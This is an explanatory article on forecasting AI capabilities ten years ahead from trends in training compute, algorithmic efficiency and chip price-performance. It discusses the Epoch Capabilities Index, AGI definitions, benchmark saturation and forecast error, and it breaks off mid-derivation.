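# Predicting AI capabilities ten years ahead from trends in computing power

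## The quantities being extrapolated and the steps from computing power to capability

Forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do often rest on forecasts of computing power. Developers train a modern AI model by having computers repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until its output fits a large body of data. The amount of arithmetic used to train the largest models has grown at a fairly regular pace for more than a decade, and more arithmetic has tended to produce better models. A forecaster can therefore extend the growth of computing power and try to infer what future models will do. This kind of trend extrapolation is one of the main ways of forecasting AI, alongside surveys of experts and prediction markets.

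The resulting claim usually has the form "computing power will grow a thousandfold, so AI will be able to do X". In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who now works at Microsoft, expects a further 1,000-fold increase by the end of 2028. He expects this to turn chatbots into near human-level agents that carry out months-long coding projects and negotiate contracts. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, predicted that AI systems would have a million times more computing capability in about ten years and would think problems through over longer periods, according to a summary of his talk in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang* (Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, 2024). *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group largely at Google DeepMind, calculates that another decade of past trends would multiply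 the total by ten billion.

Huang's figure comes to about 4 times a year, Genewein and colleagues' to 10, and Suleyman's, counted from the date of his essay, to about 13. The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Predicting ability X from growth in computing power also requires four assumptions, any of which can fail while the others hold: that spending will keep growing and chips will keep improving at past rates, that the extra computing power will make models better at their training task, that the improvement will show up in ability X and not somewhere else, and that a system that does X on a test can do X at work.

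### The basic terms

A *FLOP* (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication. Suleyman compares it to one press of the equals key on a calculator. He estimates that all of humanity, pressing once a second without rest, would need about 22 days to match what a single Nvidia GB300 chip does in one second. Chip makers quote speeds in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with a total number of FLOP. For example, Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second.

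*Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. According to Suleyman, the largest models of 2025 used more than 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s running at top speed would take about twelve days to perform that many. Real training runs take longer because the chips are idle part of the time until data reaches them.

*Inference compute* is the computation done when people use the finished model. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report by the research organisation Epoch AI, takes 10^14 FLOP per second as a plausible rate for one AI "virtual worker". An hour at that rate comes to 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, so a budget of 10^26 FLOP would cover roughly 280 million hours. The newer "reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, so the same trained model can often do better on a hard question with more inference compute.

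*Price-performance* is how much computing work per second one dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a doubling about every two years between 2006 and 2021 for the chips used in machine learning.

*Algorithmic efficiency* is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) is the standard early measurement. It found that matching AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model, took about 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012.

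Gains in price-performance and in efficiency multiply. According to Pilz and colleagues, the cost of training a model to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. A doubling of hardware price-performance every two years accounts for a factor of 4 over that period. Pilz and colleagues also cite a halving of the required compute every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 160, reasonably close to the observed fall.

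*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year. If a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train, and its developers' methods are ten times as efficient as those of 2023, its effective compute is 10^27 FLOP in 2023 terms. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that this relative figure is harder to measure than training compute, because anyone who calculates it must first choose a measure of performance at which to compare old and new methods. Suleyman instead uses the term for the calculations a computer actually completes during a training job, allowing for idle time, while Genewein and colleagues apply it to the world's whole stock of AI hardware.

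The difference between one training run and the whole stock of chips matters for a ten-year forecast. *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), treats better software as an improvement to every chip already installed, and better hardware as an improvement only to chips bought from then on. If purchases slowed, most of the benefit of new chip designs would arrive more slowly, but software gains would still reach the existing stock.

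*Loss* is a model's average error in predicting text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its loss on each word is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that appeared. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, 0.25 gives about 1.39, and 1 gives zero.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score models. MMLU, for example, consists of exam questions from many subjects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study by the policy research organisation RAND, reports that MMLU scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% for several models by 2024, with human experts at around 90%. The benchmark is then close to saturation, meaning that the best models score near the maximum and the test can no longer register much improvement.

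### From dollars to useful work

The first part of the forecast is a multiplication:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency

Epoch AI's older article *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* puts the price of computing at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. $100 million therefore buys 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises this to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Pilz and colleagues describe the same steps more cautiously, with an investment *i* that buys a compute budget *b* = f_h(*i*) and a budget that yields performance *p* = f_a(*b*), so that *p* = f_a(f_h(*i*)). Both functions improve with time. Multiplying compute by a single efficiency gain assumes that better algorithms help small and huge models by the same factor, an assumption these equations do not require.

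Three conversions follow the multiplication. More effective compute lowers the loss, a lower loss raises test scores, and higher scores may mean more useful work. The evidence for each conversion is weaker than for the one before.

Forecasters can observe spending and hardware fairly directly, though many of the inputs are company secrets that outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives yearly growth rates for training costs, training compute and chip performance per dollar. Forecasters have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models from different years, and the estimate depends on how performance is measured.

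Researchers convert compute to loss using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Sarma and colleagues describe these laws as consistent over several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Genewein and colleagues agree that the laws have given good predictions over a limited range, and note cases in which the simple formulas break down. A ten-year projection depends on the laws holding far outside the range of the data.

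Test scores follow compute more loosely. On GPQA, a benchmark of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, *AI in 2030* finds that training compute accounts for a little under half of the variation between models (R² = 0.45). Epoch AI argues that once models start improving at a task, more compute usually improves them further. While models still score no better than random guessing, it is hard to predict how much more compute they will need to start improving. This is a serious problem for a ten-year forecast, because many of the abilities people most want to forecast are absent from current models.

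The last step, from benchmark scores to performance at real work, is largely an assumption. Benchmark tasks have to be easy to grade, and much paid work is not. Epoch AI accepts this but maintains that scores still give some information about real progress. Sarma and colleagues call the relationship between such measures and general intelligence "unclear".

No one knows how much capability increases with effective compute, either. Genewein and colleagues describe two possible relationships and regard anything between them as possible too. If each equal step in capability takes another tenfold increase in effective compute, a thousandfold increase produces three steps. If capability grows in proportion to effective compute, the same increase makes systems a thousand times as capable, on whatever scale one can define.

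### Compounding over ten years

A quantity that grows steadily is multiplied by the same factor every year. If it doubles each year, after ten years it is 2^10, or 1,024, times its starting size. For any yearly factor *r*, the growth over *n* years is *r*^*n*, and the doubling time in years is log 2 ÷ log *r*. Forecasters often count in orders of magnitude instead, because these can be added from year to year rather than multiplied. Growth of 5 times a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or 7 over a decade.

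| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 58 times |
| 2 times | 12 months | 0.30 | 1,024 times |
| 3 times | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 59,049 times |
| 5 times | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 9.8 million times |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 10 billion times |

Charts of these trends nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Steady growth then appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend. The scale also makes large errors look small. A point a third of a step too high represents about twice the correct value.

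Small errors in the estimated yearly growth factor compound. If a quantity doubles every year but a forecaster estimates a factor of 2.2, the forecast growth over ten years is 2,656 times instead of 1,024, so a 10% error in the yearly factor becomes a 160% error in the result. An estimate of 1.8 gives only 357 times. When a forecast multiplies three quantities and each yearly factor is 10% too high, the product after ten years is too large by a factor of 17.

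The ten-billion-fold figure of Genewein and colleagues depends heavily on the growth rates they assume. They multiply annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, then round down to 10 to be conservative. Over a decade, the rounding alone lowers the result by a factor of more than three. They also cite a newer estimate of about 6 a year for efficiency, which would raise the ten-year result about 1,000-fold if used in place of 3. If investment stopped growing, their rounded rate would fall to 4 a year and the ten-year result to about a million-fold. They warn that the true rate could be significantly larger or smaller.

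Past data also leave the growth rate uncertain, because it depends on which years are used. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Over ten years, the 2023 rate would multiply it by about 60 million, and the later rate by about 9,500.

### Where forecasters disagree

Epoch AI makes the fullest case for compute as the main driver of progress. In its view, the most valuable algorithmic ideas have been general methods that let developers use more compute, and forecasters should assume a trend will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. *A compute-based framework* tentatively adds that efficiency gains may themselves depend on hardware, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of computing. Epoch AI extrapolates only to 2030, however, while a forecast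 to December 2036 requires the trends to hold for longer. It also treats its result as a minimum and says the method cannot predict when general intelligence, meaning AI that performs any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human, will arrive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, rejects the inference from computing power to capability. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that capability depends on knowledge of how to build a mind as well as on computing power, and that no graph of computing power contains that knowledge. Sarma and colleagues describe a related but milder view among researchers such as Yann LeCun, who expect human-level AI to need new designs as well as more compute.

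Others accept the trends in computing power, and sometimes the rapid growth of capabilities too, but doubt that useful work will follow at the same speed. Sarma and colleagues call them economic skeptics and cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a "normal technology" that spreads only as fast as organisations and regulators allow. Their favoured precedent is the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Sarma and colleagues reply that software spreads faster than machinery, and that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. But the number of users measures adoption, and the delay in the factories came between the first adoption and the productivity gains.

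## Stating a ten-year claim that can be checked

A forecast from December 2026 to December 2036 is useful only if people in 2036 can agree on whether it came true. "AI will be able to do X" usually fails this test, because X tends to be something like "research" or "an analyst's job", without specifying how well, how often or at what price the AI must do it. Forecasters call the rules for deciding whether a forecast came true its *resolution criteria*. These rules depend on what the claim is about.

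| Subject of the claim | Example for 31 December 2036 | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A dollar spent on AI chips buys at least 30 times as much computing per second as in December 2026, after inflation | Chip prices and specifications |
| An index | The best model scores at least 250 on a named index | The index's publisher, if it still exists |
| A named task | An AI system on sale completes a stated task at a stated success rate and cost | A trial with independent graders |
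| The economy | Output per hour worked in the United States has grown by at least 4% a year since 2031 | Official statistics |

Claims about inputs are the easiest to check. For example, Epoch AI already tracks the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips each quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. But claims about inputs don't by themselves imply anything about what AI can do. Economic claims matter to more people, but productivity has many causes, so a claim that AI caused productivity growth would also need rules for separating AI's effect from the others. Claims about named tasks are closest to what most people mean by "AI will be able to do X", but they take the most care to write.

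### Rewriting a vague claim

Suppose someone predicts that "in ten years AI will do the work of a financial analyst". One checkable version would be:

> At least one AI system on general sale on 31 December 2036 can build valuation workbooks (spreadsheets that estimate what a company is worth) from source files alone, without human help, for at most $50 each in 2026 dollars. In a trial covering 100 companies that a panel picks at random after the system's release, two working analysts accept at least 90 of the 100 workbooks without knowing whether a person or a machine made each one. If nobody has run such a trial by the end of 2037, the claim is unresolved.

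The thresholds of 90 workbooks and $50 are arbitrary, and the claim covers only a small part of an analyst's job. But two people who disagree about the future of AI could bet on the claim.

A claim of "90% reliability" could be true or false of the same model, depending on how many attempts count. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to company figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%. The lower figure applies if the model always gets the same questions right and the rest wrong. The higher one applies if all the questions are equally hard for it and the attempts are independent, since 0.91^5 is about 0.62.

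Cost can vary even more than the score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at 5% of the cost. However, IBTimes UK notes that Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks in Astra's, because the leaderboard left out nine that used a fallback model.

Whether a prediction proves correct can also depend on the testing set-up. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI agent in an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard test, which removes that reasoning after every move. A prediction of a score above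 90% by the end of 2026 would have been correct only under the first set-up.

### How the definition of AGI moves the date

Many long-range forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), and their dates depend heavily on how the term is defined. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records ("superforecasters"). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition, which required AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about half of 80%, or 40%.

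Metaculus, a public forecasting site, asks about two easier targets. In late July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The first must pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second must also avoid being identified as an AI in a two-hour conversation with judges, and use a robot to assemble a model car. About 1,800 people had forecast on the first question and 1,900 on the second, so the four-year gap probably comes mostly from the definitions. The further gap to 2050 is harder to interpret because the Forecasting Research Institute asked different people a different question.

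December 2036 falls between these dates, so going by the median forecasts, "AGI by 2036" is more likely than not under either Metaculus definition and unlikely under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

A ten-year claim is easier to check if it avoids the term "AGI" or defines it in full. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work, Business Standard reports. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that people may look back and date AGI to about that time, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term".

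### Why a single benchmark cannot last ten years

A benchmark score is a poor threshold for a ten-year forecast because current benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and that Claude Fable 5 then reached 88%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to an OpenAI table that the software company Vellum reproduces.

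The rise took about 14 months. During that time, in June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the test after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Tier 4 now has 43 problems instead of 50, so the first and last scores are only roughly comparable.

Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports scores of 17.6% and 52.9% for two OpenAI models released four weeks apart in late 2025. If a forecaster had chosen 50% as a threshold for 2035 when the first model came out, the second would have passed it within a month.

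A ten-year claim needs either a task that people can set again in 2036, such as the valuation workbooks, or a scale that applies across benchmarks. A much harder benchmark would not work, because scores near zero don't show how far away success is.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks together

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at such a scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model *m* a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The predicted score is

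score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, a small gain in capability raises the score a lot, so models pass through the benchmark's useful range quickly.

Suppose an old model took only benchmark A, a new model took only benchmark B, and one model in between took both. Let A have difficulty 0 and slope 1, and assume for now that B also has slope 1.

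| Model | Score on A | Score on B | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | none | 0 |
| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | none | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on A, so its ability equals A's difficulty, which is 0. The middle model scores 88% on A, which on the logistic curve puts it 2 units above A's difficulty, at 2. Its 27% on B puts it 1 unit below B's difficulty, so B's difficulty is 3. The new model scores 73% on B, which puts it 1 unit above B's difficulty, at 4. The old and new models can now be compared on one scale, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

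The answer depends on B's slope. If the slope were 2, B's difficulty would be 2.5 and the new model's capability only 3. A second linking model is needed to show which slope is right. Suppose it scores 73% on A, which gives it a capability of 1. It should then score about 12% on B if the slope is 1 and about 5% if the slope is 2. The estimate of the new model's lead therefore depends on a difference of seven percentage points near the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their data. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so the method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are.

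They fitted all the values at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

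### The trend in the index

Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The rate for models without reasoning is 6 points a year. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before that release, so reasoning models may not fully explain the faster progress.

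Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 in September 2026, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, which is slightly faster than the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though neither met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when it tried them on its own work.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched the index to a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to a range of possible capabilities for each AI model instead of finding only the best fit. Epoch AI says this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The uncertainty is considerable. An earlier Epoch AI table gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which covers about six months of progress at 14 points a year.

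Revisions of this kind are a problem for anyone betting on the index. Manifold's prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores if the method changes, and lets the person who settles the question adjust them if their meaning changes. Over ten years, that leaves a lot to one person's judgement. It would be safer to measure the future model against two existing ones, because changing the index's zero point or unit would not affect the comparison. If the top score rises from 167 by 14 points a year, it will reach about 310 by December 2036. A forecaster could write that the best model will then be at least eight times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 6 points a year, the multiple would be about four.

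### Whether equal steps on the index are equal steps in ability

The main objection to the index is that a rise of ten points need not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. The mathematics supports the objection. Replace each capability C with K = e^C and each difficulty D with B = e^D. For a slope of 1 the formula becomes

score = K / (K + B)

and every predicted score stays the same. The three models in the example now have capabilities of 1, 7.4 and 54.6 instead of 0, 2 and 4. On the original scale the two steps between them are equal, while on the new one the second step is more than seven times the first. Both scales fit the data equally well and rank the models in the same order. The equal spacing comes from the choice of formula.

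Epoch AI replies that the scale is linear, so a 10-point jump should "in theory" be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. But it says other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete. Ho and colleagues point out that capabilities rise in a straight line over time even though the fitting procedure uses no dates or figures for computing power. This is a good reason to extrapolate on their scale, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability, because there is no independent measure of how impressive a gain is.

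The objection weakens claims that progress has sped up more than it weakens a claim that some model will pass a threshold, since both scales place the same models above the threshold. The 2024 acceleration might partly reflect new mathematics and coding benchmarks that suit reasoning models. Epoch AI notes a similar acceleration, of 40%, in the length of tasks that models can complete, but those tasks also lean towards software work.

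A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues say they chose one for simplicity and accept that it cannot fully describe a model. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, uses four scales and adds human baselines. It estimates that by summer 2026 models had passed every group of people on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still led on "fluid intelligence". If that trend stays linear, models will overtake the top human groups in 2027 and 2028. Four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved the dates by a few months to years.

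## Projecting what a dollar of hardware will buy

Of the three factors that make up effective compute, FLOP per dollar has by far the longest record. People often summarize that record with Moore's law, which is actually about transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes the law as former Intel head Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years, or grow by about 40% a year. At that rate, a chip made in 2036 would hold 32 times as many transistors as one made in 2026.

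Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, but a forecast needs the chip's speed and price. For decades the distinction hardly mattered, because smaller transistors also made chips faster, cut their power use and lowered the manufacturing cost of each unit of computation. But if a new chip has twice the transistors, does twice the work and costs twice as much, Moore's law holds and the buyer still gets no more computation per dollar. Price-performance can also double without any change in transistors, when a seller halves the price of an old chip.

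Computing was getting cheaper before chips existed. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes an Epoch AI chart showing that the cost of computing fell by a factor of hundreds of billions in the 60 years from 1940, or 1.5 to 1.6 times a year. In a 2007 study, the economist William Nordhaus traced computing costs over two centuries. Farmer and Lafond cite it as evidence that the pace of improvement has risen, and that a constant growth rate may therefore be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less. Fast improvement has therefore continued through several kinds of machine. But a 60-year average could hide a slow decade or two, so improvement over the ten years to 2036 could be slower than that average.

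### The estimate for 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI calculates what buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

Each sum covers 24 types of chip, so a chip that sells in large numbers counts for more. Performance here means a chip's top speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is about 1.6 × 10^16 "bit-operations" per second, or about 6 × 10^11 per dollar at its 2025 price of $26,000.

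The average performance per dollar for all chips rose from about 5.6 × 10^11 in the first quarter of 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 in the last quarter of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters grows by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At 49%, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

Average performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79% at the end of 2025. The performance per dollar of individual chips hardly changed. A GB300, for example, offered about 2.3 times as much as an H100 both when it went on sale and two quarters later. Most of the measured growth came from buyers switching to the new generation, and it slowed once most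 of them had switched. Epoch AI's figures imply a rise of only about 2% between the last two quarters of 2025.

Longer records give similar or lower rates.

| Period | What the record compares | Growth per year | Ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 to 2001 | The cost of computing in general | 1.5 to 1.6 times | 70 to 100 times |
| 2006 to 2021 | Chips used in machine learning (Pilz and colleagues) | 1.41 times | 32 times |
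| Early 2010s to the present | Successive generations of AI chips | 1.32 times | 16 times |
| 2016 to 2025 | Nvidia's P100 and its GB300 | 1.49 times | 55 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | The average AI chip sold | 1.49 times | 54 times |

The third row comes from Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, which says performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years. Epoch AI's two current figures therefore differ by a factor of more than three after a decade. One tracks chips as they come onto the market and the other tracks the chips buyers chose, but over ten years, the performance buyers get per dollar can grow faster than that of the chips on offer only if they shift to better-value ones.

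### What the price series leaves out

Epoch AI uses the top speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets. Chips run slower in practice, partly because they sit idle until data arrives and partly because software may not suit them. If chips always ran at 40% of their top speed, a dollar would buy less computing than the specifications imply, but that amount would grow at the same rate. The estimated growth rate is wrong only if the percentage changes over time.

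The same reasoning applies to costs outside the chip. Epoch AI counts only the price of the accelerator, not the rest of the server, the network, cooling or the building. These costs make computing more expensive than the series shows, but they change the ten-year multiple only if they grow faster or slower than spending on chips.

Sellers' profit margins are harder to ignore. Epoch AI values Nvidia's chips at market prices, which include a large margin, but values the chips Google and Amazon design for themselves at manufacturing cost. Google's TPU v6e therefore appears to give about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. A shift in spending from Nvidia's chips to Google's would raise the average even if neither company improved anything.

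A rough comparison suggests that AI chip prices could halve fewer than two times before they fell below the cost of components. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips four designers made in 2025 cost about $53 billion, while its price series shows buyers spending about $196 billion on AI chips that year. The two totals don't cover exactly the same chips, and the difference has to pay for design work as well as profit. Competition could give buyers a large gain at some point in the decade, but it could not do so every year.

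### Which gains can continue

Epoch AI attributes recent progress mainly to smaller transistors, better chip designs and lower-precision arithmetic. Chips have also become bigger and more expensive.

**Smaller transistors** have been the most repeatable source of gains, but they can't shrink indefinitely. To fit 32 times as many onto the same area by shrinking alone, manufacturers would have to make each side of a transistor 5.7 times shorter. Epoch AI describes chip factories as already working at close to the scale of individual atoms, but doesn't estimate how much further transistors can shrink. Manufacturers could instead stack transistors in layers, but extra layers cost money to make.

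Energy is a more distant limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules. A 1,000-watt chip running at the H100's top speed uses about 10^-12 joules per operation. Even if each operation erased 10,000 bits, the chip would still use about 30,000 times the physical minimum. Manufacturing costs will probably limit chips long before thermodynamics does.

**Larger chips** do more work, but they also use more silicon and more memory, which is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Making chips bigger therefore raises performance per chip much more than performance per dollar, and a buyer who wants more computing can buy two chips instead. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as the P100 of 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high.

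**Specialised circuits** save money by leaving out whatever AI doesn't need. Most of the arithmetic in a large model is multiplying grids of numbers, and AI chips devote much of their area to it. Designers can make the saving from removing general-purpose circuits only once, but they can specialise further by building different chips for different stages of a model's work, as *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) expects them to do for AI agents. But a chip built closely around today's models may be a poor fit for those of 2036.

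The gains from **lower precision** are nearly exhausted. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and the three halvings from 32 to 4 make a chip about eight times faster. Only two more halvings would reach a single bit, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go further. The 49% figure excludes these gains because it multiplies speed by the number of bits, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long scores the same. The end of these gains therefore need not lower the 49%, but developers will no longer get them on top of it.

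If transistors per dollar keep doubling every two years, and each transistor does as much work as it does today, a dollar will buy 32 times as much computing power in 2036. To reach 54 times, designers and sellers would have to increase that by another factor of 1.7. This is plausible, but depends on the most heavily used source of gains lasting another ten years.

Power could also become a larger part of the cost. Epoch AI says that energy efficiency and performance per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips has drawn a fairly constant amount of power. Its figures for efficiency growth conflict, because it reports 40% a year but also a doubling every 2.7 years, which implies 29%. At 29% a year, efficiency would rise 13-fold in a decade. If performance per dollar rose 54-fold in that time, each dollar of chips would need about four times as much power as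 now.

### Why top speed is a poor guide to usefulness

A chip that generates text spends much of its time reading from memory, because for every token (a word or part of a word) it has to fetch the numbers that make up the model, and it does very little arithmetic with each. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of specifications from a chip research firm. To run at its top speed on 16-bit numbers, it would have to perform about 295 operations on every byte it read, but writing for a single user takes only about one operation per byte. Chips get closer to their top speed by serving many users at once, though each user's conversation also takes up memory.

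Better memory can improve a chip without changing its maximum computing speed. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, and reads it 43% faster. In its price series, Epoch AI treats the two as one chip with the H100's specifications, so the series doesn't reflect the improvement.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced the Inference Performance Index to deal with this problem. It estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip could serve at once. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the modeled workload has 262,000 tokens already in memory and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on memory size and speed, the connections between chips and arithmetic precision, as well as the chip's top speed.

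On this measure, the capacity of all the AI chips sold to date grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Their top speed at 8-bit precision grew 2.6 times. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures growth in price-performance. The gap between them comes largely from Blackwell chips, which made up half of the top speed but about 73% of the capacity to run agents. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as an H200.

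A forecaster who looked only at FLOP would have missed much of that gain. But extrapolating the higher rate would be a mistake, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to the VR200, to multiply capacity per chip by about 2.2 instead of 8. The index is also theoretical, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

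Measured gains vary so much with the model and the speed users want that no single figure for what a dollar buys fits every case. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, a GB300 produced 169 times as many tokens per second as an H200, at about a ninetieth of the cost per token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Even at 4 bits each, they would fill the memory of ten H200s, and the GB300s in the test belonged to a rack of 72 linked chips. On the smaller Kimi K2 models, SemiAnalysis found that a B300, from the same Blackwell generation as the GB300, produced only 2.5 times as many tokens as an H200 and cut the cost per token by about a quarter.

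### How far past trends have missed

Farmer and Lafond offer a way to work out how wrong a price forecast is likely to be. They treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, a bad year has a permanent effect because later progress starts from the higher cost, whereas in an ordinary trend line, costs return to the line.

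A forecaster doesn't know μ and has to estimate it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times that estimate. The variance of its error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

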